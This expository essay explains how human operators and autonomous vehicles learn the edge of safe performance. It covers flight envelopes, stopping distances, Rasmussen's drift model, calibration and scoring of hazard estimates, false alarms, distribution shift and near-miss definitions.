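# How operators and autonomous systems learn the limits of safe performance

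## The safe envelope and its edge

A car grips the road, and a wing carries an aircraft, only up to a limit. Past that limit the car slides or the aircraft drops, and the person or software operating it may have little control over what happens next. Engineers, psychologists and accident investigators have studied such limits since at least the 1930s, first for human operators and more recently for driving software. Both find the limit hard to learn for much the same reasons. It is usually invisible, it changes with weather, load and speed, and one sure way to find it is to cross it and risk losing control.

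The *safe envelope* is the set of conditions and actions within which an operator or system keeps control and avoids harm. Its *edge* is the limit beyond which the operator loses control or performance becomes unacceptable. The *margin* is the distance between the present state and the edge, measured in whatever unit suits the limit, such as metres of road, seconds or degrees of angle. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as ice on a bridge. *Risk* combines the probability of that harm with its severity, so the same ice is a small risk to a car at walking pace and a large one at motorway speed. An agent's estimate of hazard is a probability, and it can be badly wrong without changing the margin, which is a fact about the vehicle and its surroundings.

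### The flight envelope

Engineers can draw an aircraft's envelope as a graph, with airspeed on the horizontal axis and load factor on the vertical axis. Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 in straight and level flight and higher when the aircraft turns or pulls up. In a level turn it equals 1/cos φ, where φ is the angle of bank, so a 60° bank means a load factor of 2, or 2 G.

A pilots' handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives such a graph for a light aircraft. The left-hand edge is a curve. At 64 mph the wing can produce at most 1 G, so at any lower speed it cannot hold the aircraft up in level flight. Producing 2 G takes 92 mph, and 4.4 G takes 137 mph. The upper edge is a flat line at 4.4 G, the limit load, above which the structure may suffer damage. The right-hand edge is a maximum speed of 225 mph. Below 137 mph, a hard pull on the controls stalls the wing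 before it can overload the structure, but above that speed the same pull can bend the airframe. US rules require the structure to carry one and a half times the limit load without failing, though parts of it may bend or twist.

The curved edge comes from the stall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, passes a critical value between 16° and 20°, depending on the design. The airflow then separates from the upper surface and lift falls. The critical angle is constant for a given wing in a given configuration, but the wing reaches it at a higher speed when it carries more load. Because lift grows with the square of airspeed, a wing that must carry n times the aircraft's weight stalls at √n times its normal stalling speed. *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a university textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle, derives this relation. An aircraft that stalls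 at 50 knots in level flight stalls at about 71 knots in a 60° bank and at 100 knots under 4 G.

A pilot who has learned that "this aircraft stalls at 50 knots" has therefore learned the edge only for unaccelerated flight at one weight. The FAA fact sheet for pilots *Angle of Attack Awareness* warns that the term "stalling speed" can mislead for this reason. Even the critical angle holds only for a clean wing. Ice makes the airflow separate at a smaller angle, and according to the FAA handbook, a 0.8-millimetre layer on the upper surface cuts lift by a quarter.

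### How far a car needs to stop

The edge of the safe envelope varies at least as much on the road. On a level surface, a car can decelerate at no more than μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². At speed v, the car needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop, plus the distance vt it covers during the driver's reaction time t.

A car moving at 30 m/s (108 km/h or 67 mph) travels 45 metres before a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds begins to brake. *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, puts normal reaction times at about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. It lists emergency braking of 0.7 g or better for most cars on good pavement, compared with 0.22 g on snow and 0.15 g on ice.

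A safe stopping distance depends on how far the driver can see. American road designers provide a clear line of sight of 645 feet for a design speed of 65 mph and 730 feet for 70 mph. Interpolating between these gives about 207 metres for the car in the example. At night the headlights limit how far the driver can see. The *AET Headlights Fact Sheet* (2019), from the American motoring organisation AAA, gives a range of 300 to 450 feet (at most 137 metres) for low beams and 400 to 500 feet for high beams. The table compares the stopping distances with the designers' line of sight and the longest low-beam range. A negative margin means that the car cannot stop within the distance the driver can see.

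| Surface | μ | Braking distance | Total with reaction | Margin by day (207 m visible) | Margin on low beams (137 m visible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 65 m | 110 m | +97 m | +27 m |
| Slippery | 0.2 | 229 m | 274 m | −67 m | −137 m |
| Ice | 0.15 | 306 m | 351 m | −144 m | −214 m |

The daytime line of sight is longer than drivers need to stop on a dry road, because designers assume a slow reaction of 2.5 seconds and fairly gentle braking at 0.35 g. It is not long enough for snow or ice. The night-time figures may overstate how far headlights reach. The IIHS, an American research body funded by insurers, found that low beams reach a little over 200 feet (about 61 metres) on average, counting light of at least 5 lux at ten inches above the ground. By that measure, the car in the example has no margin at night, even on a dry road.

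If an obstacle appears 110 metres ahead, the car stops just short of it on the dry road. On the slippery road, with the same driver and the same reaction time, it hits the obstacle at about 25 m/s, having lost only a sixth of its speed. If the driver can see 100 metres ahead, the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance is 28 m/s on the dry road and 17 m/s on the slippery one. The car is the same in both cases, and a driver holding a steady speed on a straight road may not notice that the road has changed.

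### The point of no return

On the slippery road, the car passes the edge of its safe envelope 274 metres before the obstacle, about nine seconds before it would arrive at a steady speed. For most of that time, nothing is visibly wrong. An exact definition of the edge therefore has to refer to what can still happen, which depends on what one assumes about other people.

*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) collects several definitions of an unsafe state from research on automated driving. Under the strictest, a state is unsafe if the other party could force a collision despite the vehicle's best effort to avoid one. Under a milder definition, a state is unsafe if the vehicle cannot come to a collision-free stop while everyone else carries on as they are. Under the mildest, it is unsafe if the two would collide by keeping their present speed and steering.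 A car following ten metres behind another, with both travelling at 30 m/s, is safe under the two milder definitions because the car in front is not slowing down. But if the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the follower brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the follower needs a gap of 45 metres to avoid a collision. The choice among these definitions is partly a judgement about which behaviour it is reasonable to guard against.

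Once someone has made that choice, a computer can calculate the boundary. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) does this for a program that controls a car's distance from the one ahead. The boundary is a surface in three dimensions (the gap, the difference in speed, and the car's own speed), and from any state on the safe side the program is guaranteed to avoid a collision. The researchers plotted data from human driving on the same axes, and every point fell on the safe side. This is reassuring about the controller, but it also means the data contained no examples from beyond the boundary, which is a problem for anyone hoping to learn the limit from ordinary driving alone.

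The idea is much older than the computation. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, described a "field of safe travel", made up of all the paths a car can take unimpeded at a given moment. They held that this field exists "whether or not the driver is aware of it" (quoted in Shavit, 2026, *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*). On their account, drivers are skilled to the extent that the field they perceive matches the real one. Gibson and Crooks also proposed measuring the margin by dividing the depth of the field by the minimum stopping distance. If this ratio is below 1, the driver cannot stop in time. With 137 metres of lit road and the totals in the table, it is about 1.25 on the dry surface and 0.5 on the slippery one.

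A driver may be able to steer round an obstacle instead of stopping. In *The Field of Safe Motion*, published by the robotaxi company Waymo, Johnson, Engström and Victor turn the 1938 concept into a calculation of whether a driver keeps at least one collision-free escape route, given the car's capabilities and what others might foreseeably do. They note that the original stayed conceptual for almost 90 years.

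The safety margin can depend as much on the available actions as on the space. Shavit analyses a car entering a parking bay. With unlimited corrections, the car can keep about half a metre of clearance whether it backs in or goes in nose first. If the driver may change direction only once, backing in can still keep 0.44 metres, but going in nose first leaves less than 0.18. The bay and the car are the same in both cases, so a driver can't judge the margin from their dimensions alone.

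### Rasmussen's model of drift toward the edge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who had spent decades studying the risks of industrial plants, argued that people at work tend to move toward the edge of the safe envelope. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Work beyond the first is so inefficient that the business fails, and the workload beyond the second is more than people will accept. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and crossing it can lead to an accident.

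Inside the space people have a good deal of freedom, because no set of instructions covers every local circumstance. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can strike simply by working according to the rules. People use the freedom to experiment in small ways, such as doing a check later or loading a little faster. He compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own, they would have no overall direction. But management pushes for lower cost, away from the boundary of economic failure, and workers' preference for less effort pushes away from the boundary of excessive workload. Together, these pressures drive the work toward the third boundary.

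Rasmussen gives no equations, but a random walk shows how a weak pressure can move behavior a long way without anyone taking a large risk, or even deciding to take one. After 10,000 random steps of one unit each, a walker is typically about 100 units from the start, the square root of the number of steps. A bias of just 0.05 units per step in one direction adds a drift of 500 units that way.

People's belief about where the boundary lies might stop the drift. Rasmussen draws this perceived boundary short of the actual one, with an error margin between them. Safety campaigns counter the drift and help preserve that margin. This safeguard fails if the belief is wrong, or if the real boundary moves and people don't update their belief. A near miss might correct the belief if someone recognises it as one.

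Layered defences make the correction harder. In a hazardous plant, designers put several independent protections between an error and a disaster, so that one failure does no harm. Breaching one protection therefore has no visible effect. Suppose that three independent defences each fail once in 100 occasions when something goes wrong. The chance that all three fail together is one in a million. If a crew habitually skips one of them, the chance of an accident rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. Yet over 500 such occasions the crew still has about a 95% chance of seeing no accident, so the shortcut will probably look safe to them.

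Where one person's boundary lies depends on what other people have done to the remaining defences. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes equipment added by the shipyard, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, berth design, standing orders and time pressure. Different departments and companies were responsible for these factors. Each was trying to keep its own costs down, and none of them could see all of these factors together.

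The model rests mostly on accidents of this kind. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, and interprets all four accidents as the result of migration under competitive pressure rather than coincidences of independent errors. That interpretation is plausible, but because all four cases ended in disaster, they don't show how many organisations under similar pressure stopped short of one, or how fast drift normally happens. The paper explains how safe operations can become unsafe without anyone intending it, but it doesn't offer a way to predict when a particular operation will.

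Rasmussen's practical advice follows from this mechanism. When the margin between normal operation and loss of control is widened, people tend to use up the extra room, as Gibson and Crooks had already remarked about better brakes. Safety campaigns work only as long as someone keeps them going. Rasmussen thought it more promising to identify the boundaries explicitly, make them visible to the people doing the work, and give those people the chance to learn to cope at them. He added that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin, which is likely to erode unpredictably under pressure.

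### Gradual and abrupt limits

Learning to cope at a boundary is only possible if something perceptible happens before it. Rasmussen warned that a redesign meant as an improvement can reduce safety if it narrows the zone in which recovery is possible or makes the loss of control more sudden.

Rectangular and elliptical wings both have a critical angle, but they differ in how much warning the pilot gets as the wing approaches it. According to the FAA, a rectangular wing tends to stall first at the root, next to the fuselage, while the outer part keeps flying. This gives the pilot adequate warning and keeps the ailerons, the control surfaces near the wingtips that roll the aircraft, usable. An elliptical wing is more efficient but gives little warning of a complete stall, and by then the ailerons may have lost much of their effect.

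Only a gradual limit gives warning, because an operator normally has to infer the margin from changes in performance, such as a vibration, a heavier or lighter control, or a tyre beginning to slide. This is possible only if performance declines as the margin shrinks. If performance is the same with ten degrees of margin as with one, even an attentive and experienced operator cannot tell the difference by feel alone. The decline also has to start early enough to be useful. A tyre that begins to slip half a second before it loses grip gives too little warning to a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond.

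Some signals grow gradually but still mislead, because they track the demand on the system and not its capacity. In a bend, people feel a sideways push that grows with the square of speed. According to FHWA, designers set the maximum sideways friction for curves by passengers' comfort, based on 1940s research with blindfolded passengers, and not by the limit of the tyres' grip. On a flat bend with a radius of 300 metres, a car at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of about 0.14 g. That takes about a fifth of the available grip on dry pavement (μ = 0.7) and about nine tenths on ice (μ = 0.15), but the push feels the same on both.

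The safety researcher David Woods puts more weight than Rasmussen did on what happens close to the edge. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, explains that Rasmussen's pressures push a system toward its safety boundary, while for Woods the same pressures also make the system brittle, so that it performs badly near that boundary. Woods's remedy is what he calls graceful extensibility, the capacity to extend the envelope as the system nears its edge. The two accounts are compatible, and an organisation could well have both problems at once.

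Designers can sometimes add a warning before a limit that would otherwise be abrupt. They can twist a wing, or fix small strips to its leading edge, so that the root stalls first. They can also fit instruments that measure the margin directly, such as the angle-of-attack indicators that the FAA promotes for light aircraft. These show the pilot how far the wing is from its critical angle, a quantity that the agency's handbook describes as otherwise invisible. By the handbook's figures, more than a quarter of fatal accidents in general aviation happen while the aircraft is manoeuvring, and half of those involve a stall or spin. But an indicator relies on an assumption about the angle at which the wing stalls. The handbook lists contamination of the wing among the things that can limit the indicator. Ice lowers the stall angle, so an indicator set up for a clean wing could still show a safe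 margin when none is left.

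## What makes an estimate of hazard calibrated

An estimate of hazard is a probability, so no single outcome can refute it, and only a large number of cases can test it. If a driver puts the chance of skidding on a bend at 1% and then skids, the estimate may still have been right. By contrast, an angle-of-attack indicator that shows a safe margin on an iced wing is wrong, and a single flight could prove it.

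*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a driver gives each of many bends a 1% chance of a skid, about one in a hundred should end in one. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher estimates to dangerous cases than to safe ones, whatever the absolute numbers. Caution is a separate property that depends on how probable a skid has to be before the driver slows down. In everyday language, a "careful driver" can mean someone who judges danger accurately or someone who brakes a lot.

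### Scoring the estimates

Suppose three drivers each take the same 10,000 bends, of which 9,000 are dry and 1,000 icy. A driver who does not slow down skids on 0.5% of the dry bends and 5.5% of the icy ones. That makes 45 skids on dry road and 55 on ice, so the *base rate*, the frequency of harm among all the cases, is 1%. The constant driver estimates a 1% risk on every bend. The informed driver estimates 0.5% on dry bends and 5.5% on icy ones. The alarmist distinguishes icy bends from dry ones as well as the informed driver does, but overstates every risk tenfold, estimating 5% on dry bends and 55% on icy ones.

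The constant driver, who gives every bend a 1% chance of a skid, is perfectly calibrated because exactly 1% of those bends end in one. But the estimate is useless for deciding where to slow down, because it is the same for every bend. Forecasters know this problem well. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to contain any information.

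The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not:

B = (1/N) Σ (y − p)²

A perfect score is 0. Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

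B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating the parts requires grouping the cases by the probability the agent stated. Let wₖ be the share of cases that received the estimate pₖ, fₖ the fraction of those cases in which harm followed, and b the base rate.

- Reliability is Σ wₖ(fₖ − pₖ)², the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. It is zero for a calibrated agent, so a low value is good, despite the name.
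- Resolution is Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)². It is high when the estimates sort the cases into groups that really do differ in danger.
- Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It depends only on how often the harm occurs, and the agent has no influence on it.

| Driver | Estimate on dry and icy bends | Reliability (×1,000) | Resolution (×1,000) | Uncertainty (×1,000) | Brier score (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% and 1% | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
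| Informed | 0.5% and 5.5% | 0 | 0.225 | 9.9 | 9.675 |
| Alarmist | 5% and 55% | 26.325 | 0.225 | 9.9 | 36.0 |

The informed driver scores only about 2% better than the constant driver, because even on ice most passes end safely and nobody can tell in advance which ones will not. The alarmist scores far worse than the constant driver, who ignores ice. By the standard in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast must score below the uncertainty term, and the alarmist's does not. Yet the alarmist has more valuable information than the constant driver. Dividing the alarmist's estimates by ten would make them match the informed driver's, while no such correction could help the constant driver. The forecast specialists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution.

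### Danger, ability and present condition

A single figure for hazard usually combines an agent's estimates of the danger in the scene, its own normal ability to deal with that danger, and its present condition, which fatigue, worn tyres or a dirty camera may have worsened. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) separates the danger from the response in a model of self-driving cars. In the model, a road hazard exists even if the car doesn't detect it. Whether it leads to an accident depends largely on whether the perception system detects it and the driving software then responds properly.

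A simplified version shows how the estimates combine. Let h be the chance that a pedestrian steps out on a given trip, m the chance that the car misses the pedestrian, and r the chance that it responds badly after detecting one. If every such failure ends in a collision, the chance of a collision is

h × [m + (1 − m)r]

With h at 1 in 1,000, and m and r both at 1%, the car hits a pedestrian on about 2 trips in 100,000. If dirt on the camera raises m to 10%, the figure becomes about 11 in 100,000, even though the street is no more dangerous and the software has not changed. An agent that was right about the street and the software, but did not know about the dirt, would understate the risk by a factor of more than five.

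The error can lie in any of the estimates. A novice may see the ice and know that it is dangerous, but overrate their ability to steer out of a skid. *Calibration of skill and judgment in driving* is about this kind of misjudgement. An experienced driver may judge both the road and their usual skill correctly but not notice that they are tired. Two errors can also cancel. Someone who exaggerates both the danger of a bend and their own skill may arrive at the right estimate of the hazard, but their estimate will be wrong at a bend where only one of the errors applies.

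*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a safety predictor on a small physical car that steers by camera round an indoor track. A neural network takes the current image and estimates the probability that the car will still be on course up to 50 frames later. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher safety rating than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.94 in normal running but fell to 0.76 when the researchers deliberately added noise to the steering and throttle commands, although the track was the same and the individual images still looked normal.

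### Why most alarms are false

Even excellent discrimination can produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. If a danger arises on 1 in 1,000 occasions, then 100,000 occasions include 100 dangerous cases and 99,900 safe ones. An alarm that sounds in 99% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones will sound in 99 of the dangerous cases and 999 of the safe ones, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are true. To make about half of them true, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%.

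The alarm is still informative because it raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 9%. A calibrated driver who hears it estimates a 9% chance of danger rather than assuming that a crash is coming.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this argument to cars and predicted that only a small proportion of collision warnings would be true. *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* (2022) provides a check from real roads. Thirty-seven people drove two production models for more than 2,200 hours and received 2,034 warnings. Analysts watching the video judged a crash possible and imminent in nine of them, or 0.4%. Few of the rest were pure nuisance, because in most the analysts could see something ahead that deserved attention, even though they rated a crash as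 unlikely. Whether such warnings count as false depends on whether the system is meant to announce crashes or to point out situations that could lead to them.

An accuracy figure from one dataset may be a poor guide to accuracy on another, because base rates differ. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu et al., 2025) describes a monitor that estimates whether the path chosen by driving software will lead to a collision. With the alarm threshold set to catch half of all collisions, between 47% and 63% of alarms were right on recordings of ordinary driving, depending on the software. In simulated emergencies, where half of the cases were collisions, 95% were right. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the base rate alone has a large effect. If the monitor kept its detection and false-alarm rates from the emergencies but only 1 case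 in 1,000 was a collision, about 2% of its alarms would be right.

A detection rate of 99% with a false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic by current standards. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests an emergency-braking monitor on crossing traffic. The monitor braked needlessly in 1.12% of the trials without a collision and missed 24% of the collisions that braking could have avoided. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 6% of its interventions would be justified. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), an alarm that predicts when drivers will take over from the automation caught a third of the takeovers at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. With a looser threshold, it caught 57%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 10%.

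People who hear mostly false alarms may stop responding to the true ones. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. The experiment did not test rates below 25%, but if the pattern held for an alarm that is true 9% of the time, people would respond to only about 9% of the dangers, even with a detector that catches 99% of them.

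Air traffic controllers seem to behave differently. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that a much larger share of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres, 91%, were unnecessary. Controllers may have kept responding to conflict alerts because they could check them against the radar picture they were already watching, whereas Bliss's students had another task to attend to and a driver may have only a second or two.

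### When caution is worth its cost

Whether 9% is high enough to act on depends on what acting costs. Let p be the probability of harm if the agent carries on as before, L the loss if the harm occurs, and C the cost of a precaution that prevents it. Carrying on costs pL on average. The precaution costs C whether or not the danger was real. It is therefore worth taking when

p > C/L

If the precaution prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the threshold rises to C/(eL).

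Suppose that a driver who slows to a crawl on any of the 10,000 bends loses 20 units to delay but avoids a skid that would lose 1,000. Slowing down is then worthwhile when the chance of a skid is above 2%. The constant driver never slows down and loses 100,000 units to skids. The informed driver slows down only on ice and loses 65,000 units, 20,000 to delay and 45,000 to skids on dry bends. The alarmist slows down on every bend, never skids and loses 200,000 units to delay.

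A safety margin belongs in the threshold for slowing down, which can differ from one decision to the next, and not in the probability estimate, where the alarmist puts it. If skids were bad enough to justify slowing everywhere, L would be larger. At 10,000 units per skid, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the informed driver slows down on every bend without changing any estimates. An agent that builds caution into the probability applies the same exaggeration to every decision, including those where a false alarm causes large losses.

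Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose a similar rule for software that detects objects in camera images. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a possible object is real with probability p, reporting it gives a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and discarding it misses a real object with probability p. A miss counts as λ false alarms, so the software should report the object when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 1% for λ = 99. They have not yet tested the full rule, which depends on p being calibrated, especially near the threshold.

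The Brier score is a poor guide to whether an estimate of hazard is good enough for deciding whether to take a precaution. Suppose an accident has a 0.5% chance of happening and would lose 1,000 units, and a precaution that prevents it uses 1 unit. The precaution is then worth taking whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.1%. An agent that estimates the chance at 0.05% skips the precaution and loses 5 units per occasion on average, while a calibrated agent takes it and loses 1. Yet the underestimate makes the expected Brier score only 0.4% worse, raising it from 0.004975 to 0.004995. An estimate of 5% makes the score 41% worse, but the agent still takes the precaution.

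This happens because the score squares absolute differences, which are always small between small probabilities. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, is more sensitive to such errors. It gets 22% worse when the agent says 0.05% instead of 0.5%. But it doesn't account for the consequences of errors either, so anyone judging a hazard estimate also has to check which decisions it would change.

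### The outcome that a warning removes

In the rule, p is the probability of harm if the agent carries on, and an agent that heeds a warning does not carry on. The informed driver slows down on ice, so the record contains 45 skids on 9,000 dry bends and none on 1,000 icy ones. Anyone who scored the estimates against that record would conclude that 5.5% was far too high and that ice was safer than dry road. A learning system retrained on the same record would lower its estimate for ice, stop slowing down and begin to skid.

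Collision warnings are also hard to check, because if a driver brakes after a warning and there is no crash, the warning may have been false or it may have worked. *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* had analysts judge from video how likely a crash had been, then compared their ratings with how the cars slowed. In the nine cases rated imminent, the cars braked hardest and had begun to slow an average of 1.5 seconds before the warning. This supports the ratings, but they are still judgements about crashes that did not happen. A single analyst rated most of the clips, so nine may be an undercount.

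A monitor can avoid this problem by recording its estimates without acting on them. This works for mild dangers, but it would be hard to justify if someone already believes the monitor could prevent a death. Simulation allows a comparison with and without the intervention. In the simulated emergencies that Xiong and colleagues used, one driving program collided in 63.9% of cases on its own and in 23.7% when their monitor could make it brake. The simulator shows what would have happened without the intervention, but only as accurately as it reproduces the road and the other drivers.

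### Right on average, wrong in fog

Average calibration requires that harm follows in a fraction p of all cases rated p. Conditional calibration also requires this within each condition, such as fog, night or ice. The constant driver meets the average standard but understates the risk on ice by a factor of 5.5 and overstates it on dry road by a factor of 2. These errors cancel in the total, so nobody would notice them without sorting the bends by surface.

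Taylor and colleagues measured how often an object detector missed objects in different conditions. The detector gives each possible object a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. They wanted it to miss no more than 20% of objects, and chose the threshold by a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set such limits. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in each. On a second dataset, using a threshold set on clear days led to 28% to 36% of objects being missed at night.

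Lowering the threshold enough to bring the night-time rate back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A lower threshold makes the detector report more doubtful objects, but it can't make the detector better at telling real objects from shadows.

Separate thresholds also require the car to detect which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators the team tried did not isolate fog. Each condition needs its own data. Popov and colleagues put the accident rate of an average driver in Germany at around one per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive 100,000 hours in fog to expect one accident, and far longer to check an estimate of the risk. Fog at night on a wet road would need its own driving hours. Engineers therefore have to choose a limited number of conditions and accept that the estimate may be wrong within them.

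### Confidence outside the training conditions

A new condition may not appear in the data. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions a system meets differ from those in which it was trained or tested. Researchers have been concerned for years about its effect on confidence. Mao and colleagues cite studies of neural-network calibration by Guo and colleagues in 2017 and of uncertainty under shift by Ovadia and colleagues in 2019. Taylor and colleagues review later work on driving images, which found that shift led mainly to missed objects. A detector that Oksuz and colleagues tested on an unfamiliar dataset in 2023 missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of its detections were wrong. Kuzucu and colleagues showed in 2024 that recalibration could nearly halve a detector's calibration error in synthetic fog, although the fog still made it less accurate.

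Recent results are mixed and depend heavily on what the researchers count. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day images and tested them on a different dataset of fog, rain, snow and night images. They measured *expected calibration error*, which groups detections by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the fraction that was correct. Three detectors from the YOLO family had errors below 0.03 in every condition, with slightly lower errors at night than on clear days. The other two were poorly calibrated even on clear days. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night.

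The same YOLO models lost between 53% and 58% of their accuracy at night on a standard measure of detection, despite their reassuring calibration figures. The model that did best on clear days found 55% of the people in clear daytime images and 36% of those at night. Expected calibration error covers only the detections a model makes, so a pedestrian it never detects has no effect on the figure. A model's confidence in each detection may therefore be sound even when it misses most of the people in an image, so a low calibration error is no evidence that the road is clear. A car would not miss people at this rate on the road, however, because it sees a pedestrian in many successive images and may have other sensors.

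More images help less if confidence is unstable from one image to the next. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes simulated night drives in rain in which several perception models disagreed widely about the same object. Their confidence rose in sudden bursts and sometimes fell again. In those conditions, a car that waits for steady confidence may start braking too late.

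The toy car gives a more direct test because its network predicts safety, not just the presence of objects. Without correction, Mao and colleagues found an average calibration error of 0.22 with a blurred camera, 0.25 with noisy controls, 0.26 with delayed processing and 0.37 in the dark. A standard correction fitted to normal driving reduced the mean across these conditions from 0.27 to 0.22. Their own method, which moves the estimates toward 50% when the camera images look unfamiliar, reduced it to 0.12. This makes the network less overconfident, but it cannot recover information missing from the images. In the dark, discrimination for predictions 50 frames ahead was 0.55, barely better than guessing, so the best available estimate is close to the base rate for driving in the dark.

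## Near misses as measurements of distance from failure

An agent can learn a base rate by counting failures, but serious failures on the road are too rare for most drivers to do this. A long record without one is consistent with a wide range of risks. The *rule of three* gives the upper end of this range. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial is about 3/n. If that chance is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A higher p would make a record without failures even less likely.

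A driver who has taken 50 icy bends without skidding can therefore rule out only risks above about 6% per bend. The 5.5% risk in the earlier example is still possible, even though it is eleven times the risk on a dry bend.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

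By the same arithmetic, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in only five months. But the developer may change the software during that time. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour enough to make earlier results unrepresentative.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a few million miles can already be informative. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises work by Kusano and colleagues, who compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, the cars' rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower. By 56.7 million miles, the researchers could compare eleven types of crash separately, and found the largest reduction in collisions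 between vehicles at intersections. That distance is still short for measuring deaths, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a better than even chance of covering it without one.

### What counts as a near miss

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and each may provide some information about how close a failure came. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, because of luck, a late correction or a working defence. Researchers need a more exact rule to find such events in a recording.

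Some investigators count a near miss whenever the margin fell below a set value, as US investigators did for close approaches between aircraft after the 2025 midair collision near Washington. Traffic engineers often consider instead what would have happened if nobody had reacted. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a definition from 1977, under which road users are in conflict if they risk colliding when "their movements remain unchanged". Researchers who film ordinary drivers usually look for evasive action. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) counts an event as a near-crash if someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash.

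These rules give different answers in some simple cases.

| Event | Small margin | Collision if movements had stayed the same | Hard braking or swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver brakes at the limit and stops a metre short of a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A driver slows gently, in good time, for a queue at a red light | No | Yes | No |
| A driver brakes hard for a shadow on an empty road | No | No | Yes |
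| Two drivers squeeze past each other on purpose in a narrow lane | Yes | No | No |
| A sleeping driver drifts over the centre line and just misses an oncoming car, whose driver does not react | Yes | No | No |

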